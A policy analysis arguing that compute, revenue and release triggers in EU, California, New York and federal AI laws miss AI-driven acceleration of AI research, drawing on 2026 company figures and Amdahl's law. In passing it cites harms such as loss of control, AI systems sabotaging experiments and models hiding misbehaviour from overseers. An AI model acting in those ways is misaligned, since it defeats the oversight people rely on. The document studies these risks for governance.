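# Why compute, revenue and market-placement triggers in AI laws miss research acceleration

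## What a legal trigger is, and the argument against the present ones

A legal trigger is a fact, such as a company's size or the sale of a product, that makes a law's duties apply to someone. Laws on advanced AI use triggers to determine which developers have duties and when they must publish a document, assess a risk or report an accident. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws for the most capable general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation also points to a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives that would add a federal definition.

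Nearly all the triggers in these laws concern the computing power used to make a model, the developer's revenue, or the model's release to people outside the company. AI companies now use their own models to do AI research. Research acceleration is any increase this causes in the pace of a company's AI research. Critics object that the increase could be large without setting off any of those triggers.

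### Coverage triggers and event triggers

Coverage triggers determine whom a law binds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses revenue as a coverage trigger, reserving its strictest rules for "large" developers, those with $500 million or more in revenue.

Other triggers determine when a developer already covered by the law must act. Under SB 53, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Deployment and the incident are event triggers. A duty can also be triggered by a date. Every quarter, large developers must give the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which means using a model inside the company that built it without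 making it available to outsiders.

A coverage trigger takes effect once. After a developer passes the revenue threshold, earning another ten billion dollars has no further effect. An event trigger can apply repeatedly, but only to developers that a coverage trigger already includes. A law can therefore cover every important company and still impose no duty that falls due when something important happens inside one of them. It can also contain an excellent event trigger that misses the company it was meant for, because no coverage trigger includes that company.

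### Proxies, and what makes a usable one

Lawmakers decide which developers a law binds by using a measurable quantity as a proxy for danger. If a law instead bound every developer whose models are dangerous, no developer could tell whether the law applied to it, and a regulator would have to show that a model was dangerous before opening a case.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from US labour law. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue falls below the enterprise coverage threshold of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and so avoids that law's record-keeping duties. Revenue is only a rough guide to which businesses can afford a bookkeeper, but businesses already record it and inspectors can check it.

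Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and heavier bill. The report describes thresholds as "imperfect proxies". Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold sets a single cutoff, which has to be based on something measurable even when the risk itself can't be measured. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), staff of the Institute for Law & AI, defend thresholds in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They observe that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is also arbitrary, yet governments still set speed limits. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who think training compute is a poor trigger, grant in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the use of a proxy "is, in itself, no objection".

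A critic of compute triggers has to show that computing power is a poor proxy for risk in cases that matter. Saying only that the two differ proves little. The criticism is much stronger if the critic can also offer a better proxy.

To choose a better trigger, Bommasani and colleagues start with the purpose of the law. A headcount or revenue test is suitable if lawmakers want to spare startups, while test results for a dangerous capability are suitable if they are worried about its misuse. The paper then gives three practical criteria.

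- **Determination time** is the moment at which anyone can first know the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, can evaluate a model only once it exists, and learns its effect on the world only after deployment. A rule on the handling of training data is hard to apply to a developer that discovers after release that the rule covered it all along.
- **Measurability** depends on how difficult the quantity is to measure and on whether people agree about the method.
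- **External verifiability** is the ability of outsiders to take the measurement themselves. An earlier New York rule on AI left companies to decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning, because widespread "null compliance" followed.

Weil and colleagues would also judge a proxy by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to game, how clearly companies can foresee that the law will bind them, and how well it keeps its meaning as the technology changes.

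A trigger is administrable if a developer can apply it to itself in time and an outsider can check the result. The triggers that are easiest to administer are often not the ones that best track risk. Weil and colleagues accept that compute correlates less well with risk than a model's tested capabilities do, but they still want compute as the first filter because capabilities are harder to measure and define. In much of the dispute over research acceleration, critics say the present triggers track the wrong thing, and defenders reply that regulators can at least use them.

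### The triggers now in use

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, use revenue to separate the largest developers from the rest. Some federal bills combine revenue with spending on AI development. Release can also trigger duties. The EU AI Act attaches duties to placing a model on the market, which means first making it available in the Union, and the American statutes attach them to deployment, which they define as making a model available to a third party.

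One law can use all of these triggers. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer based on compute and as a large one based on revenue, and it owes a transparency report when it deploys a model. Not every threshold is rigid. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk.

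### The argument in premises

Kwon and Casper trace the trouble to an inheritance from the regulation of products. Product law assumes that a company first develops a thing and then deploys it, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that duties attach when the thing enters the market. A model that a company builds and then sets to work on its own research fits none of these assumptions well. As premises, the critique runs as follows:

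1. The duties in AI laws attach to training compute, to revenue or to release.
2. A developer's research can speed up while none of the three crosses a line.
3. Research acceleration bears on the risks that these laws address.

Therefore the duties do not respond to research acceleration: none begins, grows or falls due sooner because of it.

The deduction does not depend on the claim about risk, which only explains why the conclusion matters. These duties do not respond to a developer's rent either, and no one objects to that. The deduction does require that the duties attach only to compute, revenue or release, and the texts of the laws may not bear this out. Even Kwon and Casper, who are critics, list provisions of SB 53 and RAISE on internal use, including the quarterly summaries and a duty to review risk assessments when a developer decides to use a frontier model "extensively internally".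 Neither statute defines "extensively", so a clause like that might already be a fourth kind of trigger, or it might be too vague to trigger anything.

AI research could speed up without meeting any of these triggers. For example, a developer finishes a model and uses it internally to write code and run experiments. Running the model uses inference compute, the operations spent on a model after its training, and most of that falls outside a count of training operations. No customer gets access, so there is no release, and the model brings in no revenue. The work yields better algorithms and better training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, stress that this loop is short because an improved system can go back into the research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction.

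Training compute may even fall as research speeds up, so a compute threshold can miss the acceleration it is supposed to flag. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient architecture, and then trains a successor that needs too few operations to reach the threshold. A statute could specify whether the successor is covered because a covered model helped to invent it, and whether that changes if people, or models below the threshold, did much of the inventing. But it would have to do so in advance and in detail.

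There is good evidence that companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples, and concludes that requirements triggered by public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research. It also cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. That figure is an automation share, the part of the research that AI systems do. It is weaker evidence of faster research than it looks, because a company could hand a quarter of its research to models and move no faster.

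Defenders of the present triggers can also argue that the period before release and revenue will be short, because a developer with a lead will normally want to sell what it has built. This seems right for most companies most of the time. But the argument against the triggers requires only that such a period exist, and its strength depends on how much can happen in that time.

Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe three ways a drastic acceleration could do harm. First, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and administer it to one person at a time. Second, people could lose the opportunity and the skill to notice faults in AI systems built by other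 AI systems. Third, a company or state far ahead of the rest could escape the checks that normally constrain it.

The first two of these match the American laws well. According to CSIS, all the US bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks, and most add loss of control over AI. CSIS does not list concentrated power among the categories they cover, so the critique cannot simply fault the statutes for neglecting that harm. Chan and colleagues also say that their evidence is preliminary and in places mixed. They judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, their term for AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months or less. The premise can hold without one, because a developer whose research merely doubles in pace still reaches any given dangerous capability sooner, leaving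 less time for anyone to prepare.

### Two readings of the critique

This argument has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, the law never binds the developer, which can build a powerful model and automate its research without having any duties under that law. In the weaker version, the law does bind the developer and may impose many duties, but none of them changes as the research speeds up. The stronger version is an objection to coverage triggers, and the weaker one is mostly an objection to event triggers.

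The strong reading applied most clearly to the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026. The draft added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that threshold, a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models and have no obligations under the act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post cross-posted from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion by the post's account. In Europe, the strong reading depends on how the AI Act is interpreted, since the act does not clearly state that it covers internal models or systems, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

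Chan and colleagues support the weaker reading when they write that mandatory reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover internal AI research or "do not specify indicators to be reported". A developer can fully comply with a law that specifies no indicators and never tell a regulator how fast its research is going. Fixed reporting dates add to the difficulty. Suppose a company files a summary every quarter and its research speeds up to three times the old pace. Each filing then covers what used to be nine months of progress.

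The two readings require different evidence and different fixes. A single provision that binds a developer without revenue or releases refutes the strong reading for that statute, and a legislature can close the gap by deleting a revenue floor. Deleting the floor does not address the weaker reading. Refuting that reading requires a duty that changes in content or falls due sooner when research speeds up. The best candidates are probably clauses tied to changes in a model's capabilities, such as the reassessment requirements in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, because faster research should bring those changes sooner. Kwon and Casper object that the developer itself judges whether a change is large enough to count.

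### Three developers to test the triggers on

Arguments about "AI companies" in general tend to mix up the two readings, because the company that the law doesn't cover and the company that it covers with little effect are usually different companies. Three hypothetical developers keep the readings separate. Each uses its best model for its own research, which has sped up sharply as a result.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
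|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Earns tens of billions of dollars a year | Has investors and no revenue; has spent $3 billion on AI development in three years | Earns $600 million a year |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 operations | One model, 3 × 10^26 operations | Best model, 6 × 10^25 operations |
| What outsiders can get | Its products | Nothing | An older model |
| What it keeps for itself | Its newest models, until release | Its only model | Its best model, for its own research |

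Developer A resembles the large laboratories of 2026. It is already far above every threshold, so a trigger that fails on A fails because A has no thresholds left to cross. Developer B is the laboratory of the "Ilya loophole", with a frontier-scale model and no customers. It shows how each statute treats a developer that has the compute but no revenue and no model on the market. Developer C has revenue a little above California's line for large developers, and the compute of its best model falls between the European and American thresholds. It sells a different model from the one that does its research, so it matters a great deal whether a statute attaches its duties to a company or to a particular model.

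## What research acceleration is and how it is measured

Each of the three hypothetical developers uses its best model for its own research, and the research has sped up. With a real company, someone has to find out whether both are true. The figures that companies publish mostly cover the amount of code their models write, the share of research the models "lead" and the productivity their staff report, none of which is a measure of how much the research has sped up.

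Much of the writing on research acceleration uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which writers define differently. A research note by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists some who use it for any process in which models help produce better models and others who reserve it for growth without human help. It is more useful to name each quantity separately.

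### Five quantities

1. Research capability is what a model can do on a research task that somebody sets it, such as making a piece of training code run faster.
2. Automation share is the part of a developer's research work that AI systems do.
3. Output per researcher is what one member of staff gets done in a week, with whatever help the models give.
4. Programme output is the rate at which the developer's research as a whole yields results it can use, such as a cheaper way to train a model.
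5. Pace of improvement is the rate at which the developer's best models get better.

In these terms, research acceleration is a rise in programme output that the developer's own models cause. Nobody observes it directly, so people infer it from the other four quantities, and each inference can fail. A capable model may go unused or be used only for routine tasks. The automation share may rise while staff get no more done, because they spend the time saved checking the model's work. Each researcher may get more done while the programme produces results no faster, because there are too few chips to run the experiments. The models may improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI labour, such as a larger computing budget.

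### Why automating most of the work may not speed it up much

Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. Suppose a piece of research used to take one unit of time, AI makes a share p of it s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The research now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, that part shrinks from 0.80 of the original time to 0.08, while the other 20 percent still takes 0.20. The total is 0.28, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. An infinitely fast model would raise the speed-up only to 5 times. The automated share, p, must be measured by the time the work used to take, but companies usually measure something else. A model that writes 80 percent of the lines of code may have taken over far less than 80 percent of the hours.

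Waiting for computing power lowers the speed-up further. Suppose that in a 100-day research project, people worked for 60 days and waited 40 for experiments to run. If AI makes 80 percent of the people's work ten times faster, their 60 days shrink to about 17, but the 40 days of waiting remain. The project then takes 57 days, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. It also reports that the one attempt to measure how far extra research labour can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

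People can be the bottleneck too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

Under this formula, the same increase in the share of work automated can have very different effects on research speed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate by that share. If AI does its part of the work a hundred times faster, raising the share from 50 to 54 percent lifts the overall speed-up only from 2.0 to 2.1 times, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent nearly triples the speed-up, from 17 to 50 times. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research institute GovAI. They write that heavily automated research could still be held up by one human task, and that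 automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics hardly moved.

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work is fixed, which is not quite true of research. If a model makes experiments easier to set up, a team may run more of them, or choose better ones and so wait less, and the formula then underestimates the speedup. It can also overestimate the speedup. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it did not bring the next model four years closer.

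### The figures of 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a test of research capability that the company repeats for each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

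METR ran a comparable test and got a much less impressive result. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to cut the training time of a small language model, in which 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR had six AI models work on the task independently with a budget of up to $10,000, starting from the March 2026 record, which was already heavily optimised. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

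The starting points probably explain much of the difference. A person can quadruple the speed of Anthropic's code within a working day, while METR estimates that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) model an AI agent as a robot that helps pick apples, to explain the common complaint that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, an agent's value to a developer depends on how many easy improvements remain in the developer's research, and a score on code that has had little optimization is a poor guide to that.

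Anthropic has two figures for automation share. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also "leads" 26 percent of research and development, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" means AL4, at which a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic rated its work by examining internal records such as Slack messages. In February 2026, less than 1 percent of the work was at AL4. By August, more than 90 percent was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

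These shares could produce very different speed-ups. If 26 percent of the work is at AL4, 64 percent at AL3 and 10 percent below, and these are also shares of time, then doing the AL4 work ten times as fast and the AL3 work twice as fast makes research as a whole 2.2 times as fast. If working with Claude at AL3 makes that work only 1.2 times as fast, research as a whole is 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic has published no speeds to go with the shares. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

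OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Besides this claim about capability, OpenAI has published evidence of use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the late jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the sharpest rise in internal use came before the release that would set off a deployment trigger. Spending on agents is an input to research, so it shows that researchers find the agents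 worth having but doesn't measure how much more they discover.

Evidence on output per researcher is weaker than it looks. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported that AI had multiplied their output by about 4. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such self-reports have a poor record. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an influential 2025 study that found AI had reduced the productivity of experienced software developers, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

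In an outside review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier company survey. It concluded that the survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. More importantly for the law, METR said Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI had automated all of it.

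The remaining measure is programme output, for which there is almost no public evidence. Anthropic's closest evidence is a single project in which it gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment suggests that AI can speed up a project with a clear score, which much of a research programme lacks.

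### From faster research to better models

Even a real rise in programme output may not make models improve faster if the remaining improvements are harder to find. Economists have found that in many industries, research effort has risen while each unit of effort yields less. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still speed up in calendar time if more contributors work in parallel and build on shared results fast enough to outweigh the extra effort each step requires.

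Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, put this contest into a model. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same computing power. More capable AI adds to the research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. To measure the strength of each link they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one percent change in another. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

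return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

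The paper's estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per index point. Claude models gained 16 points on the index between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If research productivity rose fourfold over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point corresponded to a 9 percent increase, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. According to the paper, fourfold is very likely too high, and a gain in people's productivity also overstates the gain in research effort, because labour is only one of the inputs.

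This is only slightly reassuring, because the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the models changed greatly. If the last four points brought a doubling, half of the gain, each of those points was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The paper argues that the return has been rising, and cites OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In its note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

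There are also reasons to expect acceleration to come in a burst and then fade. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. If a program that makes chips run more efficiently already achieves 50 percent of the possible performance, further work can at most double that performance. Amdahl's law applies here too. If two necessary processes run one after the other, making one almost instant still leaves the time the other takes.

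The 9 percent figure is not evidence against research acceleration, because Cunningham and colleagues apply a stricter test: whether acceleration would sustain itself with no growth in staff or computing power. A developer whose research doubled in pace and then stayed at the new rate would fail that test. The doubling alone would be enough for the critique's second premise, that research can speed up without setting off any trigger.

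Measured progress has sped up. Anthropic reports that the length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. But the faster trend alone does not show what caused it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its capabilities index to early 2024. Anthropic released its coding agent only in February 2025, so agents of that kind cannot have started the trend, though they may have contributed to it since. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration in progress.

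### What an outsider could check

Anyone with access to a model can test it, so outsiders can at least partly check capability and the pace of improvement. But they need records that only the company holds to check the 80 percent of merged code, the 26 percent that Claude leads, the polls or OpenAI's spending chart. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper published in October 2026 by the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting by frontier laboratories on automation share, the computing power they devote to AI-directed experiments, or how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI. Anthropic's index, published a month earlier, so far covers one company. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the public as almost wholly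 dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Testing also requires access to the model. Outsiders can test Developer A's newest model only after A releases it, which is after the period of internal use that worries critics. They can test Developer C's older model but not the one that does C's research, and Developer B gives them no model to test.

Published estimates of normal progress are too far apart to serve as a baseline. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of building a model grows 3.5 times a year, and another that it grows 10 times a year. Growth compounds, so the higher figure is a pace about 1.8 times the lower one. Someone who doesn't know which rate is normal would have trouble noticing that a developer had nearly doubled it.

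Several groups have therefore proposed metrics that companies should collect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list fourteen and rate how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it is to share. Some concern oversight, such as the number of times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment. The table lists the metrics most directly related to the speed of research.

| Metric | Quantity it bears on | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
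|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Research capability | High | Low | Real research is messier than the tests |
| Staff reports of productivity | Output per researcher | High | Low | Subjective |
| Researchers' use of time, from tracking software | Automation share | Moderate | Low to moderate | Also shifts when company priorities change |
| Division of computing power among training, experiments and internal agents | Automation share | Moderate to high | High | Companies may classify uses differently |
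| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Automation share | High | Moderate | Also rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Number of researchers | Automation share | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | May grow while people remain the bottleneck |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Pace of improvement | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Does not show what caused the gain |

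No metric on the list measures programme output. The nearest is the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. It would fall faster if research sped up, but a developer could also make it fall faster with better data or more chips. Most of the metrics also change only after the automation has happened. The companies would collect the figures themselves, so one that feared regulation could understate its automation.

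Cunningham and colleagues want data closer to the causal question. They would like companies to disclose how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on the share of spending that goes to agents. They also suggest an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labour and computing power, to show how far one can replace the other. A cheaper version would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be useful to forecasters, but they would be guesses about hypothetical budgets, which makes them a problematic basis for a legal duty.

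### Whether the law should care about pace

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still reject the third premise, that research acceleration bears on the risks these laws address. They could argue that harm comes from what a model can do, so a model that can help someone design a pathogen is equally dangerous whether the research behind it took four years or one. On this view, the law should require tests for dangerous capabilities regardless of how long the research took. If faster research produced a dangerous model sooner, the model would also fail the test sooner, and the developer's legal duty would begin then. Faster research also brings benefits sooner, including better defences, so a law that treated speed as a harm would burden those benefits too.

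Dean Ball, whose criticism of compute triggers appears in the first section, partly supports this view in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He writes that automated research might only mean faster progress of the familiar kind, which might matter less than many in the industry believe. Returns could diminish, and most of the public might not notice the difference between very fast progress and even faster progress. He is more concerned about a change in the nature of AI. He thinks the automation of AI research merits targeted policy in either case, and he does not conclude that the law should wait to see which happens.

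Defenders of the premise answer that a failed test is useful only if someone has time to act on it. Suppose an early warning sign normally appears 18 months before a model becomes dangerous, and governments and companies need nine months to prepare a safeguard. At the normal pace, they have nine months to spare. If the pace doubles, they have none, and if it triples, the dangerous model arrives three months before the safeguard. The harm comes from those three months without a safeguard, even though every test worked and the model is no more dangerous than it would have been at the normal pace.

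Cybersecurity already provides an example of one stage of work speeding up while the next falls behind. Anthropic reports that within weeks Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that the bottleneck in defence has shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect institutions generally to fall behind in the same way, since learning what a new technology does and agreeing on a response already takes years. Haste may also produce bad law, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordinated slowdowns to leave more time for safety measures.

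Research acceleration may not leave safeguards further behind if AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, since the safeguards may then arrive sooner too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to speed up because its success is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. But they also list ways automation could help, such as AI tools for oversight and the detailed logs that AI systems leave of their work. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research, but about 12 percent of the part that went to AI-driven research. Safety's share was therefore higher in AI-driven research than in the company's research as a whole, though nearly nine-tenths of the computing power for AI-driven research still went to other work.

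The objection defeats a law that would treat fast research as an offence, but it is much weaker against one that would require a report or a test sooner when progress is faster. With frequent capability tests, there seems to be no need to measure pace for the testing itself, but those tests would not make vaccines or software patches arrive any sooner. A regulator who knows only that a model passed its last test also does not know how long that result will remain valid.

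The argument from lost time applies to faster progress from any cause. Nine months of preparation are just as inadequate when progress doubles because of extra chips as when it doubles because of AI researchers. Research acceleration matters separately because it can strengthen itself, which a purchase of chips cannot do, and because it can begin months before a better model exists for anyone to test. A regulator who wanted warning that early would have to get it from inside the company.

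## Training-compute thresholds

Training compute can give a regulator early warning of a large model, because a developer has to reserve chips before training it. The laws of the European Union, California and New York use training compute, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). But a company's research can speed up between large training runs and can also make the next run smaller.

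### The European threshold

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models, such as risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, for models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. The same figure appears in the Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, in its rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all.

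The presumption comes with a duty to notify. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total training compute before pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the developer must tell the Commission within two weeks, which may be months before the model is finished. Otherwise, it must track the total throughout the model's development and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to. The notice should give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate, which may be off by up to 30 percent. The guidelines do not require the developer to report how long the research behind the model took or who did it.

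A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the class despite its compute, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission expects the bar for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve. If research speeds up across the industry, a new model with a given set of abilities will fall well behind the frontier sooner, and its developer will have a better case for release from the duties, even though the model is no less dangerous.

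The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. Designation allows the act to cover a model that is more capable than its compute suggests, but only if someone in the Commission or on the panel knows about the model. They are least likely to know about a model that only the company's own staff use, and designating such a model is even harder because the act requires that a model be placed on the market.

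### The American threshold

California and New York use a threshold ten times as high. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, both statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other modification. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, uses the same threshold and expressly counts reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it scores.

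In Europe, crossing the threshold puts a model in a stricter class. In the American texts, it also makes the company a "frontier developer", and revenue tests then determine which frontier developers owe the heavier duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company qualifies once it has begun to train a frontier model, so the compute threshold can cover the company before the model is finished. The European notification can also come before that point.

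The American definitions have no equivalent of designation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. California encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models. Gluck notes that New York left this provision out.

### What counts as training

The American texts give little detail on how to count compute. The European Commission's guidelines give more, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority. As a general rule, the guidelines call for developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including every operation that directly helps to adjust its parameters. If a developer trains on synthetic data, meaning material generated by a model, and that data is not publicly accessible, the compute used to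 generate it counts too, even for samples the developer discarded. For example, if a model generates 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total.

The guidelines exclude compute used for tests that only measure a model, for synthetic data that anyone can obtain, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers. They also exclude compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to train a new one. The exclusion that matters most for research acceleration covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training methods and failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

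Most of an AI company's research therefore falls outside the count even before AI models do any of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much research compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) similarly assumes that training publicly released models takes 40 percent of all AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, research experiments and other uses.

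### Research agents and inference compute

A research agent is a model at work, so it uses inference compute. The guidelines include a formula for estimating a training run from its hardware, and the same formula gives a sense of how much compute a large group of agents could use:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved

Suppose that a developer runs its best model as research agents on 50,000 chips for a year. One of the Commission's worked examples uses a chip with a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second. At about 30 percent of that peak, each chip does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is

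50,000 × (3.15 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 operations

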